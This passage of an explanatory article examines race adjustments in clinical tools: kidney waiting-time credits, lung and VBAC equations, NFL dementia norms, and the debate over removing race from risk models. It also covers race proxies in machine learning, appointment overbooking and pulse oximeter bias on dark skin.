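According to a presentation from SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses US transplant data, a hospital claiming the credit needs an old laboratory result with an eGFR that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. OPTN then backdates the patient's waiting time to the day of that test. If the man with a creatinine of 3.8 had his blood test in March 2019 but started gaining time only when he went on dialysis in January 2021, he would gain 22 months of waiting time.

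That may be more time than he lost because of the race term alone, since his adjusted estimate of 20.2 would probably have fallen below 20 fairly soon. A candidate who qualifies by eGFR normally gains waiting time only from the day of registration, but the credit in effect treats him as if he would have registered on the day of the test. This seems fair, since nobody can now find out when a doctor would have referred him, but it means the credit does not measure how much time he actually lost.

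### How many patients gained

*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) gives the official count for the first year, with 13,528 patients having received credit by early January 2024. The median credit was 1.7 years, a quarter of the credits were longer than 2.9 years, and the longest was 21 years. Of these patients, 2,709 had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 158 from a living one.

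The most recent figures come from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received credit by June 2025. The median was again 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of these candidates (about 35%) received a transplant during the study.

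Many of the 7,484 patients would have received a kidney without the rule, only later, so not all of their transplants can be attributed to it. The study estimates that the rule immediately increased transplants among Black candidates by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change among everyone else.

After that jump, the rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, a decline that the trade publication ConsultantLive put in the headline of *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates but Transplant Rates Are Declining* (2026). The rate for other candidates fell just as fast, so the decline is poor evidence that the benefit to Black patients wore off. HCPLive (2026) reports that transplants from living donors didn't change significantly in either group. This is consistent with the credit having caused the rise, because a living donor usually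 gives to a particular person and waiting time hardly matters.

The effect of the 2022 ban is harder to isolate. In *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, Li (2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of all kidney transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Black candidates listed before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
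| Black candidates who qualified for waiting time through dialysis | 63.1% | 51.7% |
| Black recipients transplanted before starting dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |

The third row is the most convincing evidence of the ban's effect, because a lower eGFR should lead more Black candidates to qualify on a laboratory result. Other improvements may have little to do with the ban. Black candidates' chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year rose by 3.2 percentage points, but Asian candidates' chance rose by about as much, and deaths on the waiting list fell for every group. Li also warns repeatedly that the period after the ban includes the waiting-time credits.

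Twelve health systems in Philadelphia, working with the insurer Independence Blue Cross, dropped race from four kinds of clinical tool. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* reports that the change to the kidney tool moved 721 patients onto or up the transplant list, and that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. Durham gives later figures for two hospitals in one of those systems, Jefferson Health. Staff there corrected the waiting times of 405 patients, of whom 122 have had transplants. The two counts probably overlap, so they can't be added together. Pooja Singh, who runs Jefferson's kidney division, told Durham that the 122 would have had transplants eventually, but possibly a year or two later.

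Jazmin Evans, the other patient in Durham's investigation, learned at 18 that she had kidney disease and began dialysis in 2019. In March 2023 she learned by letter that doctors had used the race-based estimate throughout her care. A waiting-time credit brought her total to about eight years, and she had a transplant that July.

### Who the credit missed

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit, which surprised Khazanchi. Some weren't diagnosed with kidney disease until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test results to correct. Others had been tested, but at laboratories and clinics whose records their transplant hospital couldn't easily search. Some hospitals also had more staff to look for these records than others.

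The records problem was severe at one centre. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients received a correction. Of the rest, 104 lacked the laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died. All 230 active US programmes had by then certified to OPTN that they had submitted every required correction, but some patients with good claims evidently still did not get one.

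Eligibility also depends on the race field that caused the original problem. Poff confirms that a hospital wouldn't assess a candidate registered as White. Medical records often disagree with what patients say about their own race, so some people who lost time have probably missed the credit because of a clerical error. OPTN tightened the rules effective September 10, 2025, according to its *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025). Under the version that went to the board, hospitals must document how they confirm race and which records they search, and tell every candidate whether they found anything.

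No rule can credit people who died before reaching the list, and Durham found that no database counts them. Some patients who reached the list have sued over the delay.

Some clinical equations still include race. Durham counts 42 risk calculators that used race or ethnicity as of March 2025. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging clinicians to stop using race-based eGFR in medication decisions, and some chatbots have repeated the old formula. However, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions giving up race-based tools.

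### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a patient can breathe out and how fast. Clinicians interpret the result by comparing it with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Vyas and colleagues report that US spirometers lowered the expected value by 10% to 15% for patients labelled Black and by 4% to 6% for those labelled Asian.

Suppose a man's expected volume is 4.0 litres and he manages 3.0, which is 75% of the expected value. A 15% race correction reduces the expected value to 3.4 litres, so the same 3.0 litres becomes 88%. If his clinic treats anything under 80% as abnormal, the correction changes his result from abnormal to normal. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* says that this can make it harder to get treatment or disability benefits, and Durham says it can make it harder to get a place on the lung transplant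 list.

In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright used the idea that Black people have smaller lungs to defend slavery, and prescribed forced labour as the cure. A modern researcher can find a lower average for Black people in survey data without sharing his views, but the average alone doesn't explain the difference. If polluted air or childhood illness has damaged many people's lungs in one group, a separate standard for that group will count some of the damage as normal.

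The American Thoracic Society now endorses only a race-free set of values, called GLI-Global. Durham points out that this is a recommendation, so laboratories can keep the old correction.

### Birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can try for a vaginal birth next time or have another caesarean. The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) estimates her chance of success if she tries. Its original version subtracted 0.671 from the score of a Black woman and 0.680 from that of a Hispanic woman. The score is in log-odds, so each subtraction roughly halves the estimated odds of success.

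For a White woman with a 70% chance of vaginal birth, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by e^−0.671, or 0.51, gives odds of 1.19 for a Black woman with the same history, which is a 54% chance. A doctor who advised against trying below 60% would advise only the Black woman against it. The penalty for race cancelled about three-quarters of the benefit of an earlier vaginal birth (0.888), which is direct evidence that a woman can give birth vaginally.

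The choice of inputs is hard to defend. Vyas and colleagues note that marital status and insurance type also correlated with success in the underlying study, but the developers left both out. Presumably few doctors would tell a patient that her chances were worse because she was single. The calculator also had no instruction for a woman who was both Black and Hispanic. Subtracting both numbers would lower her estimate from 70% to 38%.

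Lower estimates of the chance of a vaginal birth may have discouraged doctors from offering a trial of labour to women from groups that already had higher caesarean rates than White women. A version of the calculator without race has been available since 2021.

### Test norms and the NFL's dementia payments

Race norms for cognitive tests work much like lung reference values. A raw score on a memory test is compared with the average for people of similar age and education, and sometimes of the same race:

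z = (raw score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a retired player scores 30 on a test with a standard deviation of 10. If the average for his comparison group is 50, he is 2 standard deviations below it. If the average is 43 under the norms for Black men, he is only 1.3 below. With a cutoff of 1.5, his score counts as impairment only in the first case.

The National Football League's concussion settlement paid former players who developed dementia, and test scores helped decide who qualified. Doctors assessing claims could use race norms, which required a Black player to score worse than a White player to show the same decline. Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. The league agreed in 2021 to end the practice. After testers rescored earlier results without race, hundreds of Black former players became eligible for payments or further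 medical help.

Neuropsychologists used the norms in clinics to avoid diagnosing dementia in healthy patients who had always scored lower because their schools were bad. In the settlement, a low score brought money and treatment, so the same correction denied both to players who really had declined.

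## The dispute over taking race out

Correcting the kidney equations has given thousands of Black transplant candidates back lost waiting time. But some researchers who have spent years documenting unequal care, including Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost-based score, think it would be a mistake to remove race from every other formula. They worry that a model that ignores race can also fail Black patients, if those patients are at higher risk than the model would predict from its other inputs.

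### The case for removal

The NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) sets out the argument for removal. The department recruited ten health systems to stop using race in kidney, lung and childbirth formulas. The report's premise is that race is a social category and so a poor guide to a particular patient's body. It adds that yes-or-no race terms don't fit people of mixed race, who make up one in seven babies born in the US.

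The next premise is that average differences between groups often come from disadvantage, and that adjusting for them treats the damage as normal. Suppose healthy men of a certain age and height can breathe out 4.0 litres, but polluted air has reduced this by half a litre in 40 of every 100 men in one group. The group's average is then 3.8 litres. A man from that group who manages 3.1 litres has 78% of a healthy man's volume but 82% of his group's average. If results below 80% count as abnormal, a clinic that uses the group average will classify his result as normal because lung damage in his group has lowered the average.

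The argument also depends on whether the adjustments change care. The evidence that they do is strongest for kidney care, but there is some for childbirth. In a survey the department cites, about one in five certified nurse-midwives said clinicians had used the VBAC calculator to discourage or stop women from trying for a vaginal birth.

Finally, the department thinks race terms teach doctors to believe in fixed biological differences between races, and it cites research linking that belief to acceptance of racial inequality. Testing a formula's accuracy could not detect this harm.

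### Manski's reply

A social category such as race can still help predict who will fall ill. In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski uses this point to argue that race-free models would harm patients of every race.

Manski assumes that a clinician wants the best result for each patient, that treating one patient doesn't affect another, and that the clinician has accurate risk estimates. An estimate that leaves out race gives the risk among all patients with the same usual inputs, while one that includes race gives the risk among those who are also of the same race. If the two risks differ enough to change the best treatment, a clinician who knows only the first will treat some patients wrongly. If they don't, leaving out race neither harms nor helps patients.

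Suppose a drug is worth its side effects for anyone whose risk is above 10%. Among patients who are alike apart from race, the risk is 13% for Black patients and 8% for White patients, and the two groups are equally large. A race-blind model estimates everyone's risk at 10.5%, so the White patients take a drug that does them more harm than good. If the drug were worthwhile only above 11%, nobody would get it, and the Black patients would miss a drug that would help them. Across many kinds of patient, both errors occur, so both groups end up worse off.

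*Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, by Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, extends the conclusion to imperfect measures of race. This matters because race entries in medical records are often wrong.

Manski also sees no reason to settle what race is before using it to predict risk. Doctors ask about breast cancer in a patient's family without knowing how much of the added risk comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings. Vyas and colleagues want a plausible causal mechanism behind any race term, but Manski argues that prediction requires only an association. He knew of no research on how many patients take offence at the use of race. He finds their fear of misuse understandable, but not a good enough reason to accept worse predictions.

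His answer to the charge that race terms worsen inequity is much weaker. He calls the charge unfounded if clinicians act purely in each patient's interest, but whether they do is a large part of what the critics dispute. His assumptions also exclude some of the most important cases, such as transplants, where giving one patient a kidney makes another wait longer, and cost-based scores, which accurately estimate the wrong thing. The argument works much better for decisions like prescribing statins, where there is enough for everyone.

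### How often race changes a decision

Even where Manski's assumptions hold, his proof doesn't show how much patients lose. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) estimated the loss using data on about 18,000 adults from NHANES, the national health survey. A model based on age and body mass index made large errors. Among Asian adults whose risk it estimated at 1%, about 2% had diabetes.

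One popular alternative is to replace race with the social conditions it stands in for. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023), Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues recommend tools that consider structural racism and social circumstances. In the diabetes data, however, the errors persisted after Coots and colleagues added inputs such as income, insurance, food security and family history.

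The errors did surprisingly little damage. Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening at 1 unit and the benefit of finding diabetes at 70, so screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%. For an Asian adult whose true risk is 2%, the expected gain from screening is 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 units. If a unit is worth $100, wrongly advising that person against screening costs them $40. But most people's risk is far from the threshold, so the advice was the same with or without race for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black adults. Using race gained an average of $1.50 per person, ranging from about 4 cents for Black adults to nearly $8 for Asian adults.

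In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), the researchers then examined three other decisions. In this table, one unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease or would develop it, before subtracting costs.

| Decision | Risk threshold | Same advice with or without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race |
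|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

This is awkward for both sides because race makes the predictions more accurate, but the gain in health is so small that a good reason to avoid race, such as patients' distrust, could outweigh it. Across 100 million adults, though, the average gain in the first row would total 20,000 units.

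The result changes if statins are scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of patients could have them, the cutoff would rise from a risk of 7.5% to about 12%, and using race would gain about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients. A wrong decision for patients with a risk of 8% loses only 0.5 units per 100 patients, because they barely benefit from the drug. At a risk of 12%, it loses 4.5 units per 100.

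These estimates assume that the existing models that include race are accurate. Coots and colleagues also removed race by averaging those models' predictions across groups. A newly trained race-free model with better inputs might make smaller errors.

### Race as a correction for poor records

The other inputs may also be less reliable for Black patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* that a race term can compensate for this, and illustrate how with family history of colorectal cancer.

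In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients, 200 patients of each race have a family history that raises their ten-year risk from 1% to 3%. The White patients' records list all 200 histories, but the Black patients' records list only 100. Among White patients with no recorded history, the risk is 1%. The 900 Black patients with no recorded history include 100 who have one, so their average risk is 1.2%. A race-blind model estimates a 1.1% risk for all 1,700 people without a recorded history, which is too low for the Black patients. A model that includes race can estimate the risk for each group separately.

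The study covered 77,836 adults in 12 southeastern states, of whom 69.1% were Black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2% against 4.4%), although a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer. A reported history raised White participants' odds of cancer by 74% but made no difference for Black participants.

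Zink and colleagues compared a race-blind model with one in which race could change both the starting risk and the weight given to family history. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with higher predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the other. Here, unlike in the kidney equations, removing race would give Black patients less care.

Missing family histories probably don't explain the whole result. In the example above, a recorded history still more than doubles a Black patient's risk, because the recorded entries are correct. In the study, a recorded history didn't predict Black participants' risk at all. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for other kinds of misreporting, and they suggest that unequal screening and access to care contribute to Black participants' higher risk. The overall improvement was small. The chance that the model would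 rank someone who developed cancer above someone who didn't rose from 60.6% to 61.3%.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, found a similar benefit from including race and ethnicity in a study of 4,230 patients who had had surgery. Predictions for minority patients improved, and the models became fairer on several measures.

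### When accuracy makes things worse

A race term can also make a model better at repeating unfair decisions. Suppose doctors admit 60 of 100 White emergency patients but only 50 of 100 equally ill Black patients. A model without race predicts a 55% chance of admission for everyone. Adding race changes the predictions to 60% and 50%, which are more accurate but less fair, because the label records what doctors did rather than what patients needed. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* raises a similar concern about real emergency data, warning that including race may lead models to underestimate admission for some groups. It suggests using race to audit a model instead of as an input.

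Whether race belongs in a model also depends on the purpose of the prediction. In *Use of race in clinical algorithms*, Basu (2023) distinguishes diagnostic models, which describe a patient's current condition, from prognostic ones, which forecast a risk or the effect of a treatment. According to a summary on the website Healthcare Economist, it also matters whether the model is used to identify a problem or to reward performance.

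A hospital might find that 60% of White patients and 45% of Black patients complete a rehabilitation course, because fewer of the Black patients have a car. If it used these figures to give places to the people most likely to finish, every Black patient would rank below a White patient with the same record, including the Black patients who have cars. Race would help the hospital identify patients who need a ride if it used the figures to offer free transport instead. Leaving race out wouldn't make the first policy fair, since other inputs can reveal some of the same information, but including race makes that policy worse. Medicare's administrators have largely left race out of the formulas they use to pay providers by results.

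### Race-free lung equations

The new lung equations average lung function across groups instead of applying the old White standard to everybody, as *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains. Expected volumes therefore rise for Black patients and fall for White ones. For example, if the old expected values were 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, the new value for both might be 3.7.

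| | Measured volume | Share of old expected value | Share of new expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 3.1 litres | 78% | 84% |
| Black man | 2.9 litres | 85% | 78% |

With a cutoff of 80%, the Black man's result becomes abnormal and the White man's becomes normal. If both apply for disability payments, the change helps the Black man and hurts the White man. If both apply for a job that requires normal lungs, it does the opposite. Surgeons also use the test to judge whether an operation is too risky, so a lower result could lead to an earlier diagnosis for a Black patient but could also lead a surgeon to decide against operating.

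The NYC Health Department cites a study in which the race-neutral equations increased the number of Black patients with identifiable restrictive lung problems by 40%, and an estimate that they could lead to diagnoses for another million Black people. Both figures measure changes in classification, not improvements in health. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a study of everyone listed for a lung transplant in the US between 2009 and 2015, which found evidence that race-neutral equations may improve Black patients' access to transplants.

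### Race-free heart equations

The older heart calculator, by contrast, estimated a higher ten-year risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors. KFF warned that this might lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. Boston University researchers thought the gap seemed "biologically implausible", according to *Clinical algorithms should use social factors instead of race, study says* in Becker's Hospital Review.

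The American Heart Association introduced its race-free PREVENT equations in 2023. Using them was unusual until March 2026 but is now standard, according to an opinion article in Undark, *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). PREVENT also added kidney function and heart failure, so comparing how many patients were eligible for statins before and after the change can't isolate the effect of removing race. Coots and colleagues did isolate that effect, but with the older calculator. Removing race changed the advice about statins for about 2% of people, and the race-blind version underestimated Black patients' risk.

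Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, kept race as a predictor. They note that PREVENT's developers left it out because readers might take it to imply genetic differences, and instead offered an optional deprivation score based on zip code. This score is less useful for estimating one person's risk because it is the same for everyone in an area.

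The study followed 6,940 patients at one Pennsylvania health system. Within three years, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had heart disease, heart failure or a stroke or related condition. The simplified model is:

η = −4.751 + 0.054 × age + 0.132 [if Black] + 0.150 [if a smoker] + 0.301 [if cocaine only] + 0.599 [if on heart medication] + 0.006 × systolic blood pressure

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−η)

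For a 50-year-old Black smoker who uses only cocaine, takes no heart medication and has a systolic blood pressure of 125, the risk is 32.8% with the race term and 29.9% without it. Harris and colleagues likewise calculate that removing race would understate the risk by about 3 percentage points for a Black patient at average risk, and by more for Black patients at higher risk.

That calculation deletes the race term and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. A developer who refitted the model without race would get a higher starting risk, because 59% of the patients were Black. Everyone with this profile would then get a predicted risk of roughly 31.6%, about 1 point too low for a Black patient and nearly 2 points too high for a White one.

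The evidence for the race term is also weak. In the full model, being Black multiplied the odds by 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.27, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers counted patients as free of heart disease only if they came back to the health system after three years. If Black and White patients returned at different rates, the race term may partly reflect that.

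### How far removal has gone

KFF reported in November 2026 that more specialties are giving up race-based tools. They are doing so at very different speeds. A study covered by the trade magazine For The Record found that developers had changed only seven of 48 calculators that used race. The seven included calculators for anaemia in pregnancy and urinary infections.

The New York evaluation shows what happened after specialist bodies recommended a change. Not every health system worked on every tool.

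| Tool | Race-free version recommended | Position in New York by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 2021 | All 6 health systems had adopted it |
| Lung function | 2023 | 1 of 3 had adopted it, in at least one hospital |
| VBAC | 2021 | None of 7 used the old calculator; 3 had built the new one into their records |

Cost explains part of the difference, because hospitals that wanted race-free lung tests had to replace expensive machines that had the old equations built in, and the poorest hospitals struggled to pay. Some health systems also had doubts about the VBAC calculator itself. Two discouraged use of the new version, and two said the calculator was rarely used. Health systems that hadn't built the calculator into their records said that it was still biased or that their staff seldom used it. At NewYork-Presbyterian, 23% of providers surveyed didn't know that the calculator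 no longer included race.

Race has not been fully removed even from kidney function estimates. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uneven adoption of the 2021 equation across health systems. A California Health Care Foundation brief attributes the persistence of race-based tools to divided responsibility, with clinicians, software vendors, specialist societies and insurers each controlling part of the process.

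### Normal values and predicted outcomes

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of formula as one. A lung reference value defines what counts as normal, so lowering it for one group can hide damage. A heart risk model predicts an event, and researchers can check whether it happens. If 13 of every 100 Black patients with an estimated risk of 10% have a heart attack, the estimate is too low whatever the cause, and raising it makes them more likely to be treated.

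The case for removing race is strongest for reference values and weakest for predictions of illness. The kidney equation falls between the two. It estimates how well the kidneys filter blood now, which laboratories can measure directly, so researchers could test whether its race term was correct.

The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) is harder to classify because doctors help decide the outcome it predicts when they choose to stop labour and operate. If they stop labour sooner for Black women, a race term will make the prediction more accurate, but it will also give the next doctor a reason not to let a Black woman try a vaginal birth.

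## Proxies for race and instruments that misread dark skin

Developers can easily delete the race term from an equation, but removing race from a machine learning model is much harder because some of its other inputs will differ between racial groups. Home address, for example, can indicate race where housing is segregated. Chest X-rays also carry information about race, as do vital signs, in part because pulse oximeters give higher readings on dark skin.

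### How other inputs reveal race

Redundant encoding means that the remaining inputs jointly predict a deleted input, though they can each be weak predictors of it. In a hypothetical city with equal numbers of Black and White patients, three traits are each twice as common among Black patients. A patient with one of these traits has 2 to 1 odds of being Black. If the traits are otherwise unrelated, the odds for a patient with all three are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is an 89% chance. If developers delete one trait, the other two still give an 80% chance.

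If X stands for the inputs that remain and Y = 1 for the outcome, the best possible race-blind prediction is:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, Black) × P(Black | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, White) × P(White | X)

The more precisely X reveals race, the closer a race-blind prediction comes to one that uses race openly. In the earlier example of an emergency department that admits 60% of White patients and 50% of equally ill Black patients, a race-blind model predicts 55% for everyone if its inputs contain no information about race. For any patient with all three traits, Black or White, it predicts 0.89 × 50% + 0.11 × 60%, or about 51%, even if the traits are unrelated to illness.

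To test for redundant encoding, an auditor trains a second model to predict race from the first model's inputs, then checks it on patients it hasn't seen. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that the second model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher probability of being Black than it gives a randomly chosen White patient. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

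### Race in vital signs and X-rays

In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could identify patients' race from vital signs in US intensive care records. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. Using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the first 24 hours, the model reached an AUC of 0.74 and classified about two in three patients correctly.

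Much of that information seems to come from the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger. In a version without blood pressure, the AUC was 0.72 with oxygen readings from a pulse oximeter and 0.60 with readings from arterial blood. But a model restricted to blood pressure and oxygen readings from inside an artery still reached 0.64, and the researchers couldn't say why. They suggest it may reflect how patients are chosen for an arterial line. Only about 5% of the admissions in the database met the study's entry requirements, so the patients were already an unusual group.

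Models can predict a patient's race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including in tests on X-rays from a different hospital system. They were 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

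The team searched extensively for an explanation but mostly didn't find one. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, recorded diagnoses gave 0.61 at most, and age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. The models still worked on X-rays with no abnormal findings, and on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. One ninth of an image was usually enough. However, the AUC fell to 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, so disease may contribute more than the test on diagnoses suggests, although a smaller training set could also have lowered the figure.

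Race is harder to predict from some kinds of scan than from others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and the race predictions generalized poorly to other institutions. The researchers think the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

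### Whether a model uses what it can recover

A high AUC shows that information about race is available to a model. It doesn't show that the information affects the model's diagnoses.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, comes closer to testing this. The team trained a model only to detect disease, then froze it and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer achieved an AUC of 0.86, so the features learned for diagnosis contained plenty of information about race. But the new layer may have used features that the original one ignored, and the journal version doesn't list this experiment.

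Gichoya and colleagues note that their work established no new disparities in performance, but in the same paragraph they say, less carefully, that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race. Their evidence is earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, whose chest X-ray models differed in accuracy between racial groups and wrongly classed more Black patients as healthy. Unequal errors can have other causes, though, such as less reliable diagnoses for one group in the training data. A convincing test would change the features that reveal race in an image, leave the signs of disease alone, and see whether the diagnosis changed. That's difficult while nobody knows which features those are.

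The harm is easier to trace when the inputs are ordinary records. The cost-based score reflected racial differences in past spending, and appointment scheduling reflects racial differences in attendance records.

### Overbooked appointments

Some clinics use a model to predict each patient's chance of attending, and double-book a slot when a patient will probably be absent. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied this practice with data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than others. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich in *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*.

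A later paper, *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022), explains the mechanism with an example of five patients and four half-hour slots. Patients A and B aren't Black and will probably come. Patients C, D and E are Black and are predicted to be less likely to come. The most efficient schedule puts D and E in the same slot and C in the next one. A never has to wait, and B waits only if C, D and E all turn up.

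If C, D and E each have a 50% chance of coming, any of them who comes will wait 7.5 minutes on average, and B will wait an average of 3.75 minutes. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, a patient who keeps the appointment loses time because similar patients often miss theirs.

The researchers tested four fixes. The last column shows how much worse each schedule was than the standard one on a combined measure of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime.

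| Repair | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted chance of attending | None | 14% |
| Remove socioeconomic inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |

The second row is an example of redundant encoding. The team removed zip code, marital status and employment status, but the patients' history of missed appointments still correlated with race. The fix in the third row kept the predictions but changed what the scheduling software was set to minimise. This required each patient's race, and it was fairer and cheaper than hiding socioeconomic information from the model.

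A longer wait is a fairly mild harm compared with a delayed transplant, but Shanklin and colleagues worry that it is self-reinforcing, because patients who find care harder to get may stop seeking it.

A no-show model can also pass a bias check and still produce unequal waits. HealthDay's *Model developed for predicting missed appointments in primary care* describes a model whose developers detected no bias against patient characteristics. Its most important input was the number of days between the request and the appointment, a delay that a clinic can shorten. But if one group misses more appointments, accurate predictions are enough to create the gap in waiting times that Samorani and colleagues found, so the clinic would have to check waiting times as well as the model.

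### Pulse oximeters

The oximeter readings that helped to reveal race in the intensive care data can also be inaccurate for patients with dark skin. An oximeter shines two wavelengths of light through the finger and estimates oxygen saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, can raise the reading. A patient may then have dangerously low oxygen but a reading that looks normal, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia.

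The best-known figures come from a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues, who compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements taken within ten minutes of them. Among oximeter readings between 92% and 96% at the University of Michigan Hospital, arterial saturation was actually below 88% for 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

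*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that this study, like nearly all recent ones, pooled devices from several manufacturers and so can't support a claim about any particular model. That's fair, but the pattern has also appeared in other settings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more occult hypoxaemia among Black patients on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found occult hypoxaemia in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for White children.

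Most of these studies used race as a stand-in for skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), Martin, Doidge and colleagues instead measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer in 903 intensive care patients in England. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given to COVID patients for home use. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

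Even a difference that small matters a great deal near a threshold. For example, if patients' true saturation is 92%, and a device's readings for light skin average 93% with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of those readings will be 95% or higher, which looks reassuring. If the average is 1.5 points higher for dark skin, the share rises to 40%.

Martin and colleagues counted how often pulse oximeters read above 94% when the true oxygen saturation was 92% or lower. Depending on the device, this happened in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for patients with dark skin and in 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with light skin. The choice of device also matters, since the worst one for light skin missed a larger share of cases than the best one for dark skin.

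The devices also gave fewer false alarms on darker skin. All five read too low at high oxygen levels, so the upward shift in readings on darker skin made them more accurate in that range. The average error across all readings can therefore be similar for every skin tone even when the rate of missed cases of low oxygen differs widely, and the current international standard relies on such an average. Poor circulation in the fingers of these critically ill patients may have made the bias worse than it would be at home.

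### Delayed treatment

During the pandemic, oxygen thresholds helped determine who got COVID drugs. Respiratory Therapy reported an early estimate that oximeters were 29% less likely to identify Black patients as eligible for treatment than White patients, and 23% less likely to identify Hispanic patients. The estimate used a statistical model to infer patients' true oxygen levels.

In *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023) used arterial measurements from a large US hospital chain to identify patients whose blood oxygen saturation was low enough to need treatment (below 94%) while the oximeter read 94% or higher. The odds of this were 46% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients. Patients with these misleading readings got treatment after a median of 7.3 hours,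 compared with 6.5 hours for the others.

The odds of readmission were also 2.4 times as high in the group with missed need, though the confidence interval is wide (1.39 to 4.18). A median delay of 48 minutes seems unlikely to explain all of that difference. Deaths in hospital were no more common in that group. The effect of a misleading reading didn't differ significantly by race, so on this evidence Black patients are worse off mainly because they get more misleading readings.

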